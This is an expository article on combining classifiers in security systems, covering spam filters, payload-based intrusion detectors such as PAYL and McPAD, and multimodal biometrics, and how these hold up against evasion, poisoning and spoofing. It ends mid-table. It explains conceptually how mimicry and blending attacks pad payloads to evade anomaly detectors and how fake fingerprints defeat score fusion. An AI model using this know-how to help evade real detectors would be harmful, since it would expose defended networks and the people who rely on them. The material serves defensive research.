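# Why security systems combine classifiers, and what theory says about it under attack

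## Combining classifiers, and what changes when someone attacks them

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes. In computer security, the two classes are usually malicious and legitimate. A spam filter classifies e-mails, an intrusion detection system classifies network traffic, and a biometric system checks whether the person at the sensor is who they claim to be. Many such systems run several classifiers on the same item and combine the outputs into one decision. This combination is called an ensemble or a multiple classifier system, and the classifiers in it are its members.

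Ensembles came into security from pattern recognition, where a large body of theory and experiment had shown that they often make fewer errors than single classifiers. That work concerned data that nobody had tampered with. In security, spammers and intruders practice evasion, which means rewriting a message or reshaping an attack until the classifier lets it through. The older theory does not imply that an ensemble is harder to evade than one good classifier.

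In *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (2008), Biggio, Fumera and Roli noted that proposals for making classifiers harder to evade rested on qualitative and intuitive arguments, along with some experimental evidence. In *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (2009), they wrote that security systems used ensembles widely, but mainly for "intuitive and qualitative" reasons, and that nobody had formally analysed whether ensembles made evasion harder.

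An impostor who has to pass face, fingerprint and voice checks needs three fakes instead of one. Similarly, a network attack that several models must classify as normal has more to imitate than one that faces a single model. Biggio and colleagues knew of authors who had argued this way for biometrics and of one paper that did so for intrusion detection. They knew of none for spam filtering, although working spam filters already had the structure of an ensemble. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on the assumption that a change which fools one classifier won't fool the others, and whether that holds depends on the classifiers and on the attacker.

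### Scores, thresholds and combining rules

A classifier works from features, which are measured properties of an item, such as whether an e-mail contains a certain word or how often a certain byte occurs in a network packet. It uses the features to compute a score that is higher for more suspicious items, and it flags the item when the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a legitimate item that gets flagged, and a false negative is a malicious item that gets through. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives and fewer false negatives.

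Security systems often use one of four rules to combine the members of an ensemble. The ensemble can add or average the members' scores and compare the result with a threshold, or it can take a majority vote. It can also flag an item when any member raises an alarm (OR), or only when every member does (AND). SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source spam filter, uses the first rule. It runs several hundred tests on each e-mail and adds up the scores of the tests that the e-mail satisfies, with a default spam threshold of 5. Snort, an open-source intrusion detection system, uses OR, so it treats a packet as an attack if the packet satisfies at least one test. Most of SpamAssassin's tests are fixed detectors, not learned from data, but Biggio and colleagues treat each one as a member because the combining rule works the same way.

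The choice of rule matters a good deal. Suppose that three members each miss 10% of malicious items and flag 1% of legitimate ones, with independent errors.

| Rule | Malicious items missed | Legitimate items flagged | Members an attacker must silence if all three alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 10% | 1% | 1 |
| OR | 0.1% | 2.97% | 3 |
| Majority vote | 2.8% | 0.03% | 2 |
| AND | 27.1% | 0.0001% | 1 |

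The sum rule has no row because its errors depend on the sizes of the scores and on the threshold. The last column counts members, not the attacker's effort. If all three members rely on the same suspicious word, an attacker may evade all of them by deleting it.

### Why ensembles do well on ordinary data

Security designers had several reasons, most of them sound, for preferring an ensemble to one large classifier. When the features are of very different kinds, such as face images and voice recordings, training one classifier on each kind is simpler than training a single model on everything, and it can also work better. A single classifier with very many features is also prone to over-fitting, which means learning accidental patterns in the training data that do not recur. Ensembles are also easier to maintain. When a new trick appears, the operator of a filter like SpamAssassin can add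 a test for it without changing the others, and can delete tests for tricks that spammers have abandoned.

The mathematical case for combining members that use different features comes from Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998), in *On Combining Classifiers*. They start from the ideal decision. If R members make measurements x1, …, xR of the same item, the best choice is the class w with the highest probability given all the measurements together, P(w | x1, …, xR). Computing that probability requires the joint distribution of everything that the members measure, which is rarely practicable. The derivation therefore assumes that the measurements are independent of one another within each class. The joint distribution then splits into factors, and the best class is the one with the largest value of

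P(w)^−(R−1) × P(w | x1) × … × P(w | xR).

This is the product rule. For the sum rule they add a second assumption, that no member's evidence moves the probability of a class far from its starting value P(w). Writing each P(w | xi) as P(w)(1 + δi) with a small δi, multiplying out and dropping every term that contains two or more δs leaves

(1 − R)P(w) + P(w | x1) + … + P(w | xR).

If all classes are equally likely at the start, the class with the largest such total also has the largest average. If each member outputs only the class it rates most likely, instead of probabilities, the sum becomes a majority vote.

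The second assumption is implausible whenever the members are any good, as Kittler and colleagues concede, but the sum rule still did best in their experiments. On recordings of 37 people, a voice check had an equal error rate (the rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent) of 1.4%, a profile check 8.5% and a frontal face check 12.2%. The sum rule lowered the rate to 0.7%, while the product rule stayed at 1.4% and taking the highest single probability gave 12.2%, no better than the face check alone. Kittler and colleagues attribute the result to errors in the members' probability estimates, which damage a sum less than a product. Under the product rule, one member can veto a class by giving it a probability near zero. When they combined four recognisers of handwritten digits, such vetoes made the product rule worse than any of the four alone.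 An attacker could exploit this, since getting one member to assign "malicious" a probability near zero could be enough to decide the outcome.

The test on those 37 people consisted of 37 genuine claims and 37 × 36 impostor claims, which compared each person with the other 36. The measured correlations, which were weaker between face and voice than within either, also came from ordinary recordings. Halving the error rate under these conditions is a real gain in accuracy, but nobody in the experiment tried to fool the system with a photograph or a recording of somebody else's voice.

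A more general account, which also covers members that share their features, comes from Dietterich, in *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning*. An ensemble beats its members, on this account, if they are accurate (better than guessing) and diverse (wrong on different items). Dietterich gives three reasons why it is often possible to build such ensembles:

- With little training data, many different classifiers fit equally well, and averaging them lowers the risk of having picked a bad one.
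- Learning algorithms get stuck in local optima, so several runs from different starting points can together come closer to the truth than any one run.
- A weighted sum of simple classifiers can represent a boundary between classes that none of them could represent alone.

In all three cases the aim is to approximate one fixed function from examples. The items to classify do not change in response to the classifier.

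### The vote of three, and the assumption behind it

The majority vote is the clearest example of how much cancelling errors can achieve. Suppose three members each err 10% of the time, independently. The vote errs if exactly two of them err, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, or if all three do, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001. The vote's error rate is therefore 2.8%, a little over a quarter of each member's. Adding members lowers it further, to 0.86% with five and 0.09% with nine.

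The gain from voting depends mostly on the members making errors independently. In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues worked out what happens without independence by listing every way three equally accurate members can distribute their errors over a small set of items. If each member is right 90% of the time, the majority vote is always right when no two members err on the same item, but other distributions can lower its accuracy to 85%. On 20 items, each member makes two errors, and if these six errors are arranged so that two members err on each of three items, the vote gets those three wrong. If all three members err on exactly the same items, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, so combining them gains nothing.

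Kuncheva and colleagues found 28 possible patterns of errors for members that are each right on six items out of ten. The vote was more accurate than it would be with independent members in 12 patterns, as accurate as a single member in 11, and less accurate than a single member in five. They do not claim to know which patterns are likely in practice, and they found no simple relation between the vote's accuracy and the usual pairwise measure of dependence. On average, though, the vote was more accurate when members made errors on different items. A designer who wants this benefit therefore has to check the members' errors on data, and the check is reliable only to the extent that those data resemble what the system later receives.

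Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, use the term stationarity for the usual assumption that future items come from the same distribution as the training items. An attacker breaks this assumption. Independence of errors also depends on the distribution, so three members may err independently on last month's spam, and a spammer may still find a message that all three pass. Even with perfectly independent members, the vote misses 2.8% of ordinary malicious items, and an attacker who finds one such item can keep sending it.

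Suppose a fraction c of all malicious traffic is crafted to fool all three members, and the rest is ordinary. A single member then misses 0.1 + 0.9c of the malicious traffic, and the vote misses 0.028 + 0.972c. The advantage of the vote is 0.072(1 − c), which is 7.2 percentage points without crafted items, 3.6 points when half the traffic is crafted, and zero when all of it is. Classical theory does not address c, because c depends on how difficult crafted items are to make. Biggio, Fumera and Roli found that whether the ensemble makes them more difficult had not been examined.

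Voting can even do harm. When members err independently and each is wrong more than half the time, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single member. If manipulation raises each member's error rate on malicious items to 60% and the errors remain independent, the three-member vote errs on 64.8% of those items, by the same formula that produced 2.8%.

### Evasion and poisoning

Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes. The first is influence. A causative attack changes what the classifier learns by altering its training data, while an exploratory attack looks for weaknesses in an already trained classifier by probing it or analysing it offline. The second axis is specificity, which runs from targeted attacks, aimed at one or a few items, to indiscriminate attacks, for which any success will do. The third is the kind of damage. An integrity attack gets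 malicious items accepted as legitimate. An availability attack causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes useless, for instance by making an intrusion detector reject legitimate web connections until the administrator switches it off.

Causative attacks are now more commonly called poisoning, and exploratory attacks are called evasion, as Biggio and Roli (2017) note in their survey *Wild Patterns*. In what follows, poisoning means changing the training data so that the classifier trained on it later makes errors. Evasion, which is narrower than "exploratory", means changing a malicious input so that an already trained classifier lets it through. Probing a classifier to learn how it decides counts as preparation for evasion.

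The two attacks call for different evidence, because an ensemble may limit the influence of a few corrupted training examples and still misclassify an input carefully designed to evade it, or the reverse. The closest thing to evidence on poisoning in the classical literature is Dietterich's experiment with random label errors. He compared bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the training data, with AdaBoost, which trains members one after another and gives more weight to the examples that earlier members got wrong. With the errors added, AdaBoost overfitted badly, while bagging worked very well. So how an ensemble is built can matter a great deal when the training data contain errors. But random errors are a milder test than poisoning, since a poisoner would choose which examples to corrupt.

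A classifier that keeps learning from fresh data can follow gradual changes in the traffic, so it relies less on the assumption that the traffic stays the same. But Barreno and colleagues note that continuous learning also lets an attacker steer the classifier, perhaps too gradually for anyone to notice. The defences they matched to their classes of attack were regularisation (a penalty on complicated classifiers), randomisation and hiding information, and did not include combining classifiers.

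### Measuring resistance to evasion

Testing whether one system is harder to evade than another requires a measure of hardness. Hardness of evasion is the effort an attacker needs to get past the system. For features that are either present or absent, and whose presence counts as a sign of malice, Biggio and colleagues defined it as the smallest number of features the attacker has to change to evade the system, averaged over malicious items. They assumed an attacker who knows the whole system and can remove any feature as easily as any other. Suppose a filter gives four features the weights 3, 2, 2 and 1 and flags an e-mail that scores 5 or more. A message with all four features scores 8. Removing the heaviest feature lowers the score to 5, which is still flagged, and also removing a feature of weight 2 lowers it to 3, so this message takes two changes to get past the filter.

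The chapter's assumption that an attacker can change every feature equally easily is an acknowledged simplification. A spammer can respell a word in a second but cannot so easily do without the link that the message is meant to deliver. The assumption that the attacker has full knowledge of the system is a worst case, but a defensible one for open-source systems like SpamAssassin and Snort, whose rules anybody can read.

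Later theory mostly uses a different quantity, adversarial risk. The ordinary risk of a classifier f is its expected error rate on items x with true class y:

R(f) = E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Adversarial risk lets an opponent first replace each item by the worst one within a stated limit:

AR(f) = E[ max over x′ in B(x) of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ].

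B(x) is the set of permitted versions of x, for example all e-mails that differ from x in at most k features. It includes x itself, so adversarial risk is never lower than ordinary risk. In spam filtering, B(x) would normally contain only x when x is legitimate, because senders of legitimate mail are not trying to have it blocked.

Hardness and adversarial risk can rank systems differently, even though both are calculated from m(x), the least number of changes that gets a malicious item x through (0 if it passes already). Hardness is the average of m(x). The adversarial risk on malicious items, with a limit of k changes, is the share of items for which m(x) is at most k. Suppose system A can be evaded with one change for half of all malicious items and nine for the other half, while system B always takes five. Both have a hardness of 5. If an attacker can make up to three changes, A lets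 half of the items through and B lets none through. If the limit is six, A still lets half through, but B lets them all through. A claim that an ensemble is harder to evade therefore needs to specify how many changes the attacker can make, or at least include results for several limits.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Papers on ensembles in security make three different claims, often in the same paragraph: that an ensemble is more accurate, that it detects more attacks, and that it is harder to evade. The table of combining rules shows that a rule can improve accuracy or detection while worsening the other. On 10,000 items, 100 of them malicious, a single member makes about 109 errors (10 misses and 99 false alarms). The majority vote makes about six errors and also catches more of the malicious items. OR catches nearly all 100 malicious items, more than any other rule, but raises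 about 294 false alarms and is the least accurate. AND is more accurate than a single member, with about 27 errors, but misses nearly three times as many attacks.

How hard a classifier is to evade is a separate question from how accurate it is, because evasion involves attacks that are not yet in the data. Biggio and colleagues call accuracy "static" because it measures performance against one fixed attack strategy, the one recorded in the training examples. The ranking of two classifiers can reverse as simulated attacks grow stronger, which Biggio and Roli illustrate with a hypothetical pair in which the more accurate classifier is also the more fragile. For instance, a test for a newly popular spam phrase raises detection on the day an operator adds it, but if spammers can reword the phrase without effort, the test makes the filter barely harder to evade a week later.

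Combining classifiers can also make a filter harder to evade. One of the two designs in the 2009 chapter divides a filter's features among several classifiers and combines their decisions with OR. An attacker must then get past every classifier that raises an alarm, which can take more changes than getting past a single classifier that uses all the features. But each classifier has less information, and any one of them can flag a legitimate message, so Biggio and colleagues expected that this design might also produce more false positives.

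## Network intrusion detection with several models of normal traffic

Intrusion detection systems detect attacks in two main ways. A misuse detector compares network traffic with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic differs too much from it. Anomaly detectors can catch attacks that nobody has described yet, but they usually raise more false alarms.

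Snort is a misuse detector. It relies on hand-written rules for known attacks, such as a rule that looks for a virus signature in a packet's data (Wang and Stolfo, 2004, *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection*). Because Snort combines its rules with OR, an attacker has to avoid every rule that matches the attack, but an attack that no rule describes gets through without any disguise. A new rule therefore mostly extends the range of attacks that Snort detects. It makes an already covered attack harder to disguise only if it checks a part of the attack that older rules ignore.

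Early work on ensembles of trained classifiers in this field was also about detection. According to Perdisci, Gu and Lee (2006), in *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection*, Giacinto, Roli and Didaci (2003) combined classifiers for misuse detection to improve accuracy, in *Fusion of Multiple Classifiers for Intrusion Detection in Computer Networks*. Perdisci, Gu and Lee knew of no earlier work that used an ensemble to make an anomaly detector harder to evade. They set out to build such a detector and to improve on an existing one, PAYL.

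### PAYL and the order of bytes

PAYL, which Wang and Stolfo built at Columbia University, models the payload of a packet, meaning the data it carries apart from the headers. It counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. During training it computes the average frequency and the standard deviation of every byte value over many normal payloads, separately for each port (the number that identifies a service, such as 80 for web requests) and each payload length. It merges the models of neighbouring lengths when they hardly differ. For a new payload with byte frequencies x0, …, x255, it computes the distance from the matching model:

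d = Σ |xi − mi| / (σi + α).

Here mi is the average frequency of byte value i in training, σi is its standard deviation, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. PAYL raises an alarm if d exceeds a threshold. Suppose a byte value makes up 8% of normal payloads on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If it makes up 12% of a payload, it adds about 2 to the distance. A threshold of 256 allows every byte value to differ from its average by one standard deviation.

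Wang and Stolfo tested PAYL on the DARPA 1999 data, simulated traffic that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had collected for evaluating intrusion detectors. The best version detected 57 of the 97 attacks that a payload model could find, with a false positive rate below 1% on each port. It did well on web requests and file transfers, where the attacks contained bytes that are rare in normal traffic, and less well on e-mail and remote logins, whose normal content varies more.

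They also tried it on traffic to their own department's web server, where it found packets from the Code Red II worm. A model trained on the August traffic flagged 1.3% of the September packets, while a model trained on the September traffic flagged 0.09% of them. The main reason was that people uploaded PDF files in September, the season for student applications, and nobody had done so in August. Traffic can thus differ from the training data without an attack.

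The distance depends only on the proportions of the bytes. Two payloads that contain the same bytes in a different order get the same score, even though they may have quite different effects on the computer that receives them. An attacker can therefore stay under the threshold by re-encoding a malicious payload and adding filler until its proportions look normal, which is called a mimicry attack. Wang and Stolfo considered PAYL resistant to it because each site has its own profile of normal traffic, and an attacker would have to observe that traffic for a long time and then work out how to imitate it. This makes the attack harder to prepare, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has done the preparation. Fogla and colleagues, including Perdisci and Lee, built such an attack in *Polymorphic Blending Attack* (2006), and it evaded both PAYL and a version of PAYL that counts pairs of adjacent bytes.

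### Eleven models of the same packet

Counting longer sequences of bytes recovers some of their order, but the number of features soon becomes unmanageable. There are 256^n possible sequences of n bytes, which means 65,536 pairs and about 16.8 million triples. Perdisci and colleagues avoided this by counting pairs of bytes a set distance apart. In the string "GET", the adjacent pairs are GE and ET, and the only pair with one byte in between is G and T. They varied the number of bytes in between, ν, from 0 to 10, which gives eleven descriptions of every payload, each with 65,536 features.

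The frequency of such a pair is a sum over all the longer sequences that start with one of its bytes and end with the other:

p(a, b) = Σ p(a, c1, …, cν, b), summed over all values of c1, …, cν.

The pairs therefore carry some information about longer sequences, using a small fraction of the resources those sequences would require, but do not determine them completely. For example, a source that produces only AAA, ABB, BAB and BBA, in equal shares, has the same pair frequencies at both distances as a source that produces all eight three-letter strings of As and Bs equally often.

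Perdisci and colleagues then reduced the 65,536 features with a clustering algorithm from text classification, which merges features into k groups and adds up the frequencies within each group. They used values of k between 10 and 160. The algorithm requires the frequency of each pair in attacks as well as in normal traffic. They had no representative sample of attacks, so they assumed that all pairs are equally frequent in attacks. Under this assumption, the algorithm groups pairs that are about equally common in normal traffic. With 40 groups, each feature covers about 1,600 pairs on average, and an attacker can exchange one pair for another in the same group without changing the feature.

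For each value of ν they then trained a one-class support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns a boundary around normal examples only. Training selects some of the normal payloads xi and gives them weights αi. A new payload z counts as normal if its weighted similarity to them is high enough:

Σ αi exp(−γ‖xi − z‖²) ≥ ρ.

Training also sets the threshold ρ, after the designer chooses what share of the training packets may fall outside the boundary. The ensemble flags a packet if at least six of its eleven members classify it as abnormal.

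### What the 2006 experiment measured

The normal data were five days of web requests to a server at Georgia Tech in 2004. The first day, with 384,389 packets, was used for training, and the other four, with 1,315,433 packets, were used to measure false positives. The attack data contained 18 attacks, totaling 126 packets. Eight of the 18 came from a single exploit against Windows Media Services: the original, six versions from a tool that disguises the code differently each time, and one blending attack of three packets built to evade the adjacent-pair version of PAYL. An attack counted as detected if the system flagged at least one of its packets.

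| Detector | False positive rate | Attacks detected (of 18) | Attack packets detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAYL, single bytes | 0.15% | 17 | 69.1% |
| PAYL, single bytes | 5.70% | 18 | 73.8% |
| PAYL, adjacent pairs | 0.13% | 17 | 96.0% |
| PAYL, adjacent pairs | 11.26% | 17 | 97.6% |
| Ensemble of eleven SVMs | 0.004% | 17 | 68.5% |
| Ensemble of eleven SVMs | 0.07% | 17 | 79.0% |
| Ensemble of eleven SVMs | 0.49% | 18 | 99.2% |

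The detectors differed most on the blending attack. The ensemble caught it at a false positive rate of 0.49%, while the single-byte version of PAYL needed about 4% and the adjacent-pair version missed it even above 11%. The ensemble also found the other 17 attacks at a false positive rate of 0.004%, much lower than PAYL needed in these tests.

The ensemble clearly improved on PAYL, but most of the improvement did not come from voting. Perdisci and colleagues scored each detector by the area under its curve of detection rate against false positive rate, for false positive rates from 0 to 10%, scaled so that a perfect detector scores 1. With 40 feature groups, the best single SVM scored 0.9875 and the ensemble 0.9892. They also built an ensemble of eleven members that used PAYL's distance instead of SVMs. With ten feature groups, it scored 0.9758, while its best single member scored 0.9965,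 higher than any ensemble in the paper. Perdisci and colleagues suspect that the members were too alike and made the same errors, even though each used a different set of features.

That best single member is a problem for the paper's argument. It used only adjacent pairs, merged into ten groups, and it detected all 18 attacks, including the blending attack, at a false positive rate of about 0.1%. Perdisci and colleagues reply that an attacker could easily adapt the blending attack to this one classifier, while the ensemble would be much harder to evade. They may be right, but they tested neither claim. That would have required two adaptive attacks, each designed with knowledge of the defence it targets, one against the single classifier and one against the ensemble. Their only blending attack targeted a third system.

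### Is passing six models harder than passing one?

Perdisci and colleagues argue that an attacker must evade several models of normal traffic at once, which is "intuitively harder" than evading one. Whether this is true depends first on the combining rule. Under the OR rule, the ensemble raises an alarm if any member does, so a payload must pass every member to pass the ensemble. The ensemble is therefore at least as hard to evade as its hardest member, provided the members keep the thresholds they had on their own.

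An ensemble that decides by majority vote may be easier to evade than one of its members alone. With eleven members, the attacker needs to fool only six and can ignore the other five, which may include the hardest to fool.

The paper's more precise argument is about the length of the byte sequences an attacker must imitate. An attacker who matches the normal frequencies of all sequences of n bytes also matches those of all pairs with up to n − 2 bytes between them. The attacker can most easily pass six of the eleven members by matching the six shortest distances, ν = 0 to 5, for which n = 7 is enough. By the same reasoning, the attacker would have to match all eleven distances under OR, which takes n = 12, but would need to pass only one member under AND, which takes n = 2. The attack algorithm of Fogla and colleagues becomes less likely to succeed as n grows, so raising n from 2 to 7 should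 help against it.

Perdisci and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs to imitate the distribution of 7-byte sequences, but their derivation shows only that doing so is sufficient. An attacker could instead imitate the pair frequencies directly, or even just the sums within each feature group, and would only have to come close enough to pass six thresholds. In the slides for their conference talk, they do consider an algorithm designed for the pairs, and claim only that it would have to evade at least half of the models at the same time.

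They also point out that finding a perfect re-encoding by substituting single bytes is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. This offers less protection than it seems to, because the attack on PAYL used only an approximate re-encoding, and every detection threshold allows some approximation.

How much six models improve on one also depends on how much they overlap. All eleven members compute their features from the same bytes, so a single change to the payload affects all of them. For example, adding filler that resembles ordinary traffic moves the byte-pair frequencies at every distance closer to normal.

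The published false positive rates suggest that the overlap was large. When Perdisci and colleagues set each member to reject 1% of its training packets, the ensemble flagged 0.49% of normal test traffic. If the members had raised false alarms independently at 1% each, six or more would have agreed on fewer than one packet in a billion. To reach 0.49% with independent errors, every member would have had to flag about 17% of normal traffic. The members evidently flagged many of the same normal packets. This does not establish how much they overlap on attacks, but it is a reason to doubt that an attacker who has evaded five of them must solve an entirely separate problem to evade the sixth.

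Perdisci and colleagues concede that, in theory, a single PAYL that counted 7-byte sequences would be as hard to evade as their ensemble. But it would need 256^7 features, about 7 × 10^16, so the ensemble is more practical. By this account, the protection comes from the extra information about byte order, and combining classifiers is an efficient way to use that information. The paper does not compare the ensemble with a single SVM trained on all eleven descriptions together, which would have been more revealing. With 40 groups per description, that SVM would need only 440 features.

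### Combining rules and the price of false alarms

*McPAD* (Perdisci, Ariu and colleagues, 2009) developed the design further, again combining one-class classifiers trained on payloads. According to lecture slides from Stanford University, it uses the same spaced pairs and feature clustering, with five combining rules: majority vote, and the average, product, minimum and maximum of the probabilities that the classifiers assign to a payload under their models of normal traffic. McPAD treats a payload as an outlier if its combined value falls below a threshold.

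With a common threshold, the minimum rule is equivalent to OR, because the minimum falls below the threshold when at least one member's probability does. The maximum rule is equivalent to AND, because the maximum falls below the threshold only when every member's probability does. The product rule resembles OR, because one member's low probability can be enough to flag a payload. Under the average rule, members that assign the payload a high probability of being normal can outweigh one that assigns a low probability, which helps an attacker who has imitated normal traffic well at some distances and badly at others.

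OR is the rule an attacker would least like to face, but it raises more false alarms. *McPAD* stresses that false positives are the real limit on intrusion detection, and that a useful system may need a false positive rate of 0.00001 or lower. The reason is that attacks are rare. Suppose one packet in 100,000 belongs to an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attack packets with a false positive rate of 0.00001. Per 100,000 packets, it raises an average of 0.9 true alarms and 1 false alarm, so about 47% of its alarms are real. If OR combines ten independent members that each have this false positive rate, false alarms rise to almost 10 per 100,000 packets. With detection still at 90%, only about 8% of alarms are real. Even if the ten members together caught every attack, only about 9% would be real.

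The 2006 ensemble had a false positive rate of 0.49% at the setting that caught the blending attack. By the same calculation, only about one in 500 of its alarms would be real at that setting. Over the four days of test traffic, it would raise about 6,500 false alarms, or about 1,600 a day. At the strict setting, the ensemble detected 68.5% of attack packets with a false positive rate of 0.004%. About 15% of its alarms would then be real, but it missed the blending attack.

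A designer can offset the false positives that OR adds by lowering each member's false positive rate. Ten independent members would each need a rate of 0.000001 to keep the ensemble at 0.00001. Reaching that rate requires looser thresholds, so each member accepts more payloads, and the ensemble is no longer guaranteed to be at least as hard to evade as its hardest original member. Snort can use OR over many rules because a narrow signature seldom matches normal traffic.

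Unless the members' false alarms overlap less often than chance would predict, OR produces the most false alarms when all ten members are independent. If all ten flagged exactly the same packets, OR would add no false alarms, but it would also detect no more attacks and be no harder to evade. The disagreement among members that adds false alarms is also largely what makes OR useful.

The 2009 claims about evasion are more modest than those of 2006. Perdisci, Ariu and colleagues report that McPAD detects attacks carrying shellcode (a small program that typically gives the intruder control) very accurately at very low false positive rates, even when the code changes its appearance from one attack to the next. For advanced blending attacks, they say only that detection remains relatively high "in some cases".

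### Enclosing legitimate data from two sides

Besides making the attacker pass several similar models, an ensemble can change the shape of the region accepted as legitimate. A classifier trained on both legitimate and malicious examples draws a boundary between them. Much of the space on the legitimate side may contain no training examples, and an attacker can move a malicious item there without making it resemble the legitimate examples. A one-class classifier avoids this by flagging whatever differs from the legitimate examples, but it doesn't use information about known attacks.

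Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015), in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, combined one-class and two-class classifiers to enclose the legitimate examples in a tighter boundary. In experiments on spam and malware detection, this improved security against evasion without a significant loss of accuracy when there was no attack. The reason for combining classifiers is clearer here than in the 2006 ensemble, because the two types compensate for different weaknesses. Biggio and colleagues also present the method as an alternative to learning methods that are slow to compute and designed against specific manipulations. As with PAYL, however, a malicious item whose features closely match those of legitimate ones still falls inside the boundary.

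### Tests from 2026

Recent studies use flow records or connection statistics (such as durations and counts) instead of payload bytes. They generate attacks with standard algorithms that alter these features. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) describes earlier findings on ensembles as mixed. One study it reviews found that voting ensembles were not necessarily better than single models under attack, and another found that they were more robust.

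Alatawi's own experiment used 6.3 million flow records from a collection of several datasets. Alatawi used eight algorithms to alter malicious records until they fooled a neural network, then tested whether the altered records also fooled other detectors. The three plain ensembles combined nine of the models that had done best on unaltered data. One took a majority vote, one averaged probabilities, and one trained a further classifier on the members' outputs. All three did well on unaltered records. With altered records included, their balanced accuracy (the mean of the detection rate and the share of normal traffic correctly passed) averaged 0.87. LightGBM, one of their members, scored 0.91 by itself, and a small neural network scored 0.89.

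Between 52% and 60% of the altered records got past these ensembles, but the success rate depended heavily on the attack. Projected gradient descent, which changes the features in many small steps, succeeded 98% of the time against the plain ensembles, while another algorithm succeeded only 9% of the time.

Adversarial training, in which a model also learns from altered records, helped more. Alatawi scores detectors with an index from 0 to 1 that rises with balanced accuracy and macro-F1, a related measure of classification quality, and falls with successful evasion. The plain ensembles averaged 0.74. An adversarially trained LightGBM scored 0.95, and an ensemble of adversarially trained LightGBM models scored 0.98, so combining added at most 0.03 to the gain from adversarial training. LightGBM itself adds up the outputs of many decision trees, 100 in this study, so even this comparison is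 not quite between one classifier and many.

The test was also fairly easy for the ensemble. The same eight algorithms generated the altered records for both training and testing, and none of them attacked the final ensemble directly. The algorithms changed values in flow records without any check that an attacker could produce real traffic with those values.

*Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-stage system. In the first stage, seven classifiers pass their outputs to an eighth, which decides whether the traffic is benign. Traffic judged benign then goes to an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reconstruct normal records, which raises an alarm if its reconstruction error is too large. Either stage can raise an alarm, so the system combines them with a logical OR.

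In the main comparison, this system was trained on altered records, while the seven single classifiers were trained only on unaltered ones, so its advantage over them can't be credited to the ensemble. Despite this disadvantage, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a record by the most similar training records, had a higher F1 score than the system on one of the two datasets. The F1 score balances false alarms against missed attacks.

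In a more informative experiment, Soltani and colleagues switched parts of the system on and off. On the NSL-KDD dataset, the first stage alone detected 72.4% of attacks. Adding the autoencoder raised this to 77.8%, adding adversarial training instead raised it to 90.3%, and adding both raised it to 93.0%. On the UNSW-NB15 dataset, adversarial training added 13.7 percentage points and the autoencoder about 0.2. Most of the gain thus came from the adversarial training data. The experiment did not include a single classifier with adversarial training, so it does not measure how much the seven members of the first stage contribute.

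Soltani and colleagues also report detection but not the corresponding false alarms. They set the autoencoder's threshold at the 95th percentile of reconstruction errors on validation data. If those data are normal traffic, the system flags at least about 5% of similar normal traffic. If one item in 100,000 is an attack, even perfect detection would then leave about 5,000 false alarms for every real attack.

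## Face and fingerprint recognition when one trait is faked

The classifiers in the intrusion detection ensembles all take the same packet as input, so one change to it could affect every classifier. Biometric ensembles have an advantage because a camera and a fingerprint sensor measure different parts of the body. A silicone fingertip doesn't make the attacker's face look like someone else's. If separate measurements were enough to make an ensemble hard to fool, a system that combines face and fingerprint recognition should be hard to fool by faking only one of them.

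Spoofing means presenting a fake trait, such as an artificial fingerprint or a photograph. Ross, Nandakumar and Jain argue in their *Handbook of Multibiometrics* (2006) that using several traits deters spoofing because an impostor would have to fake all of them at once. *An Evaluation of Score Level Fusion Approaches for Fingerprint and Finger-vein Biometrics* (2018) still gives the difficulty of spoofing several traits as a reason for combining them.

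The argument for combining traits mixes the claim that an impostor must fake every trait with the weaker claim that two traits are harder to spoof than one. Tests since 2009 contradict the first claim for the usual ways of combining scores. The evidence on the second is mixed.

### How a system combines two traits

In verification, a person claims an identity and presents a face, a finger or both. A genuine user is the person they claim to be, and an impostor is not. For each trait, a matcher compares the new sample with the one stored for the claimed identity and outputs a score. A high score means the samples are similar, so it counts in the person's favour, unlike a high score from a spam filter, which indicates suspicion. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors that the system lets in, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine users that it turns away.

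Score fusion is the biometric term for combining the matchers' scores. Three rules recur in the tests:

- The sum adds the scores, after rescaling them to a common range.
- The weighted sum gives more weight to the matcher that better separates genuine users from impostors in the training data.
- The likelihood ratio divides the probability of the observed scores among genuine users by their probability among impostors.

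For a face score s1 and a fingerprint score s2, the likelihood ratio is

p(s1, s2 | genuine) / p(s1, s2 | impostor).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the two scores for a genuine user divided by their probability for an impostor. If the scores are independent among genuine users and among impostors, it equals the product of the face and fingerprint ratios. When the probabilities are correct, no other rule makes fewer errors than one based on this ratio. But designers usually estimate the impostor probabilities from people who present their own face and finger, and an impostor with a fake finger produces quite different scores.

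A system can also combine the matchers' decisions. The AND rule lets a person in only if both matchers accept, and the OR rule lets a person in if either does. These rules combine acceptances, whereas the earlier ones combined alarms. A biometric AND therefore corresponds to the OR rule in Snort, because a single rejection is enough to stop the attempt.

### One fake fingerprint under different rules

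Suppose a face matcher and a fingerprint matcher each accept 1% of ordinary impostors, who fake nothing, and reject 2% of genuine users. Their errors are independent, and a fake fingerprint gets past the fingerprint matcher 80% of the time.

| System | Ordinary impostors accepted | Impostors with a fake fingerprint accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
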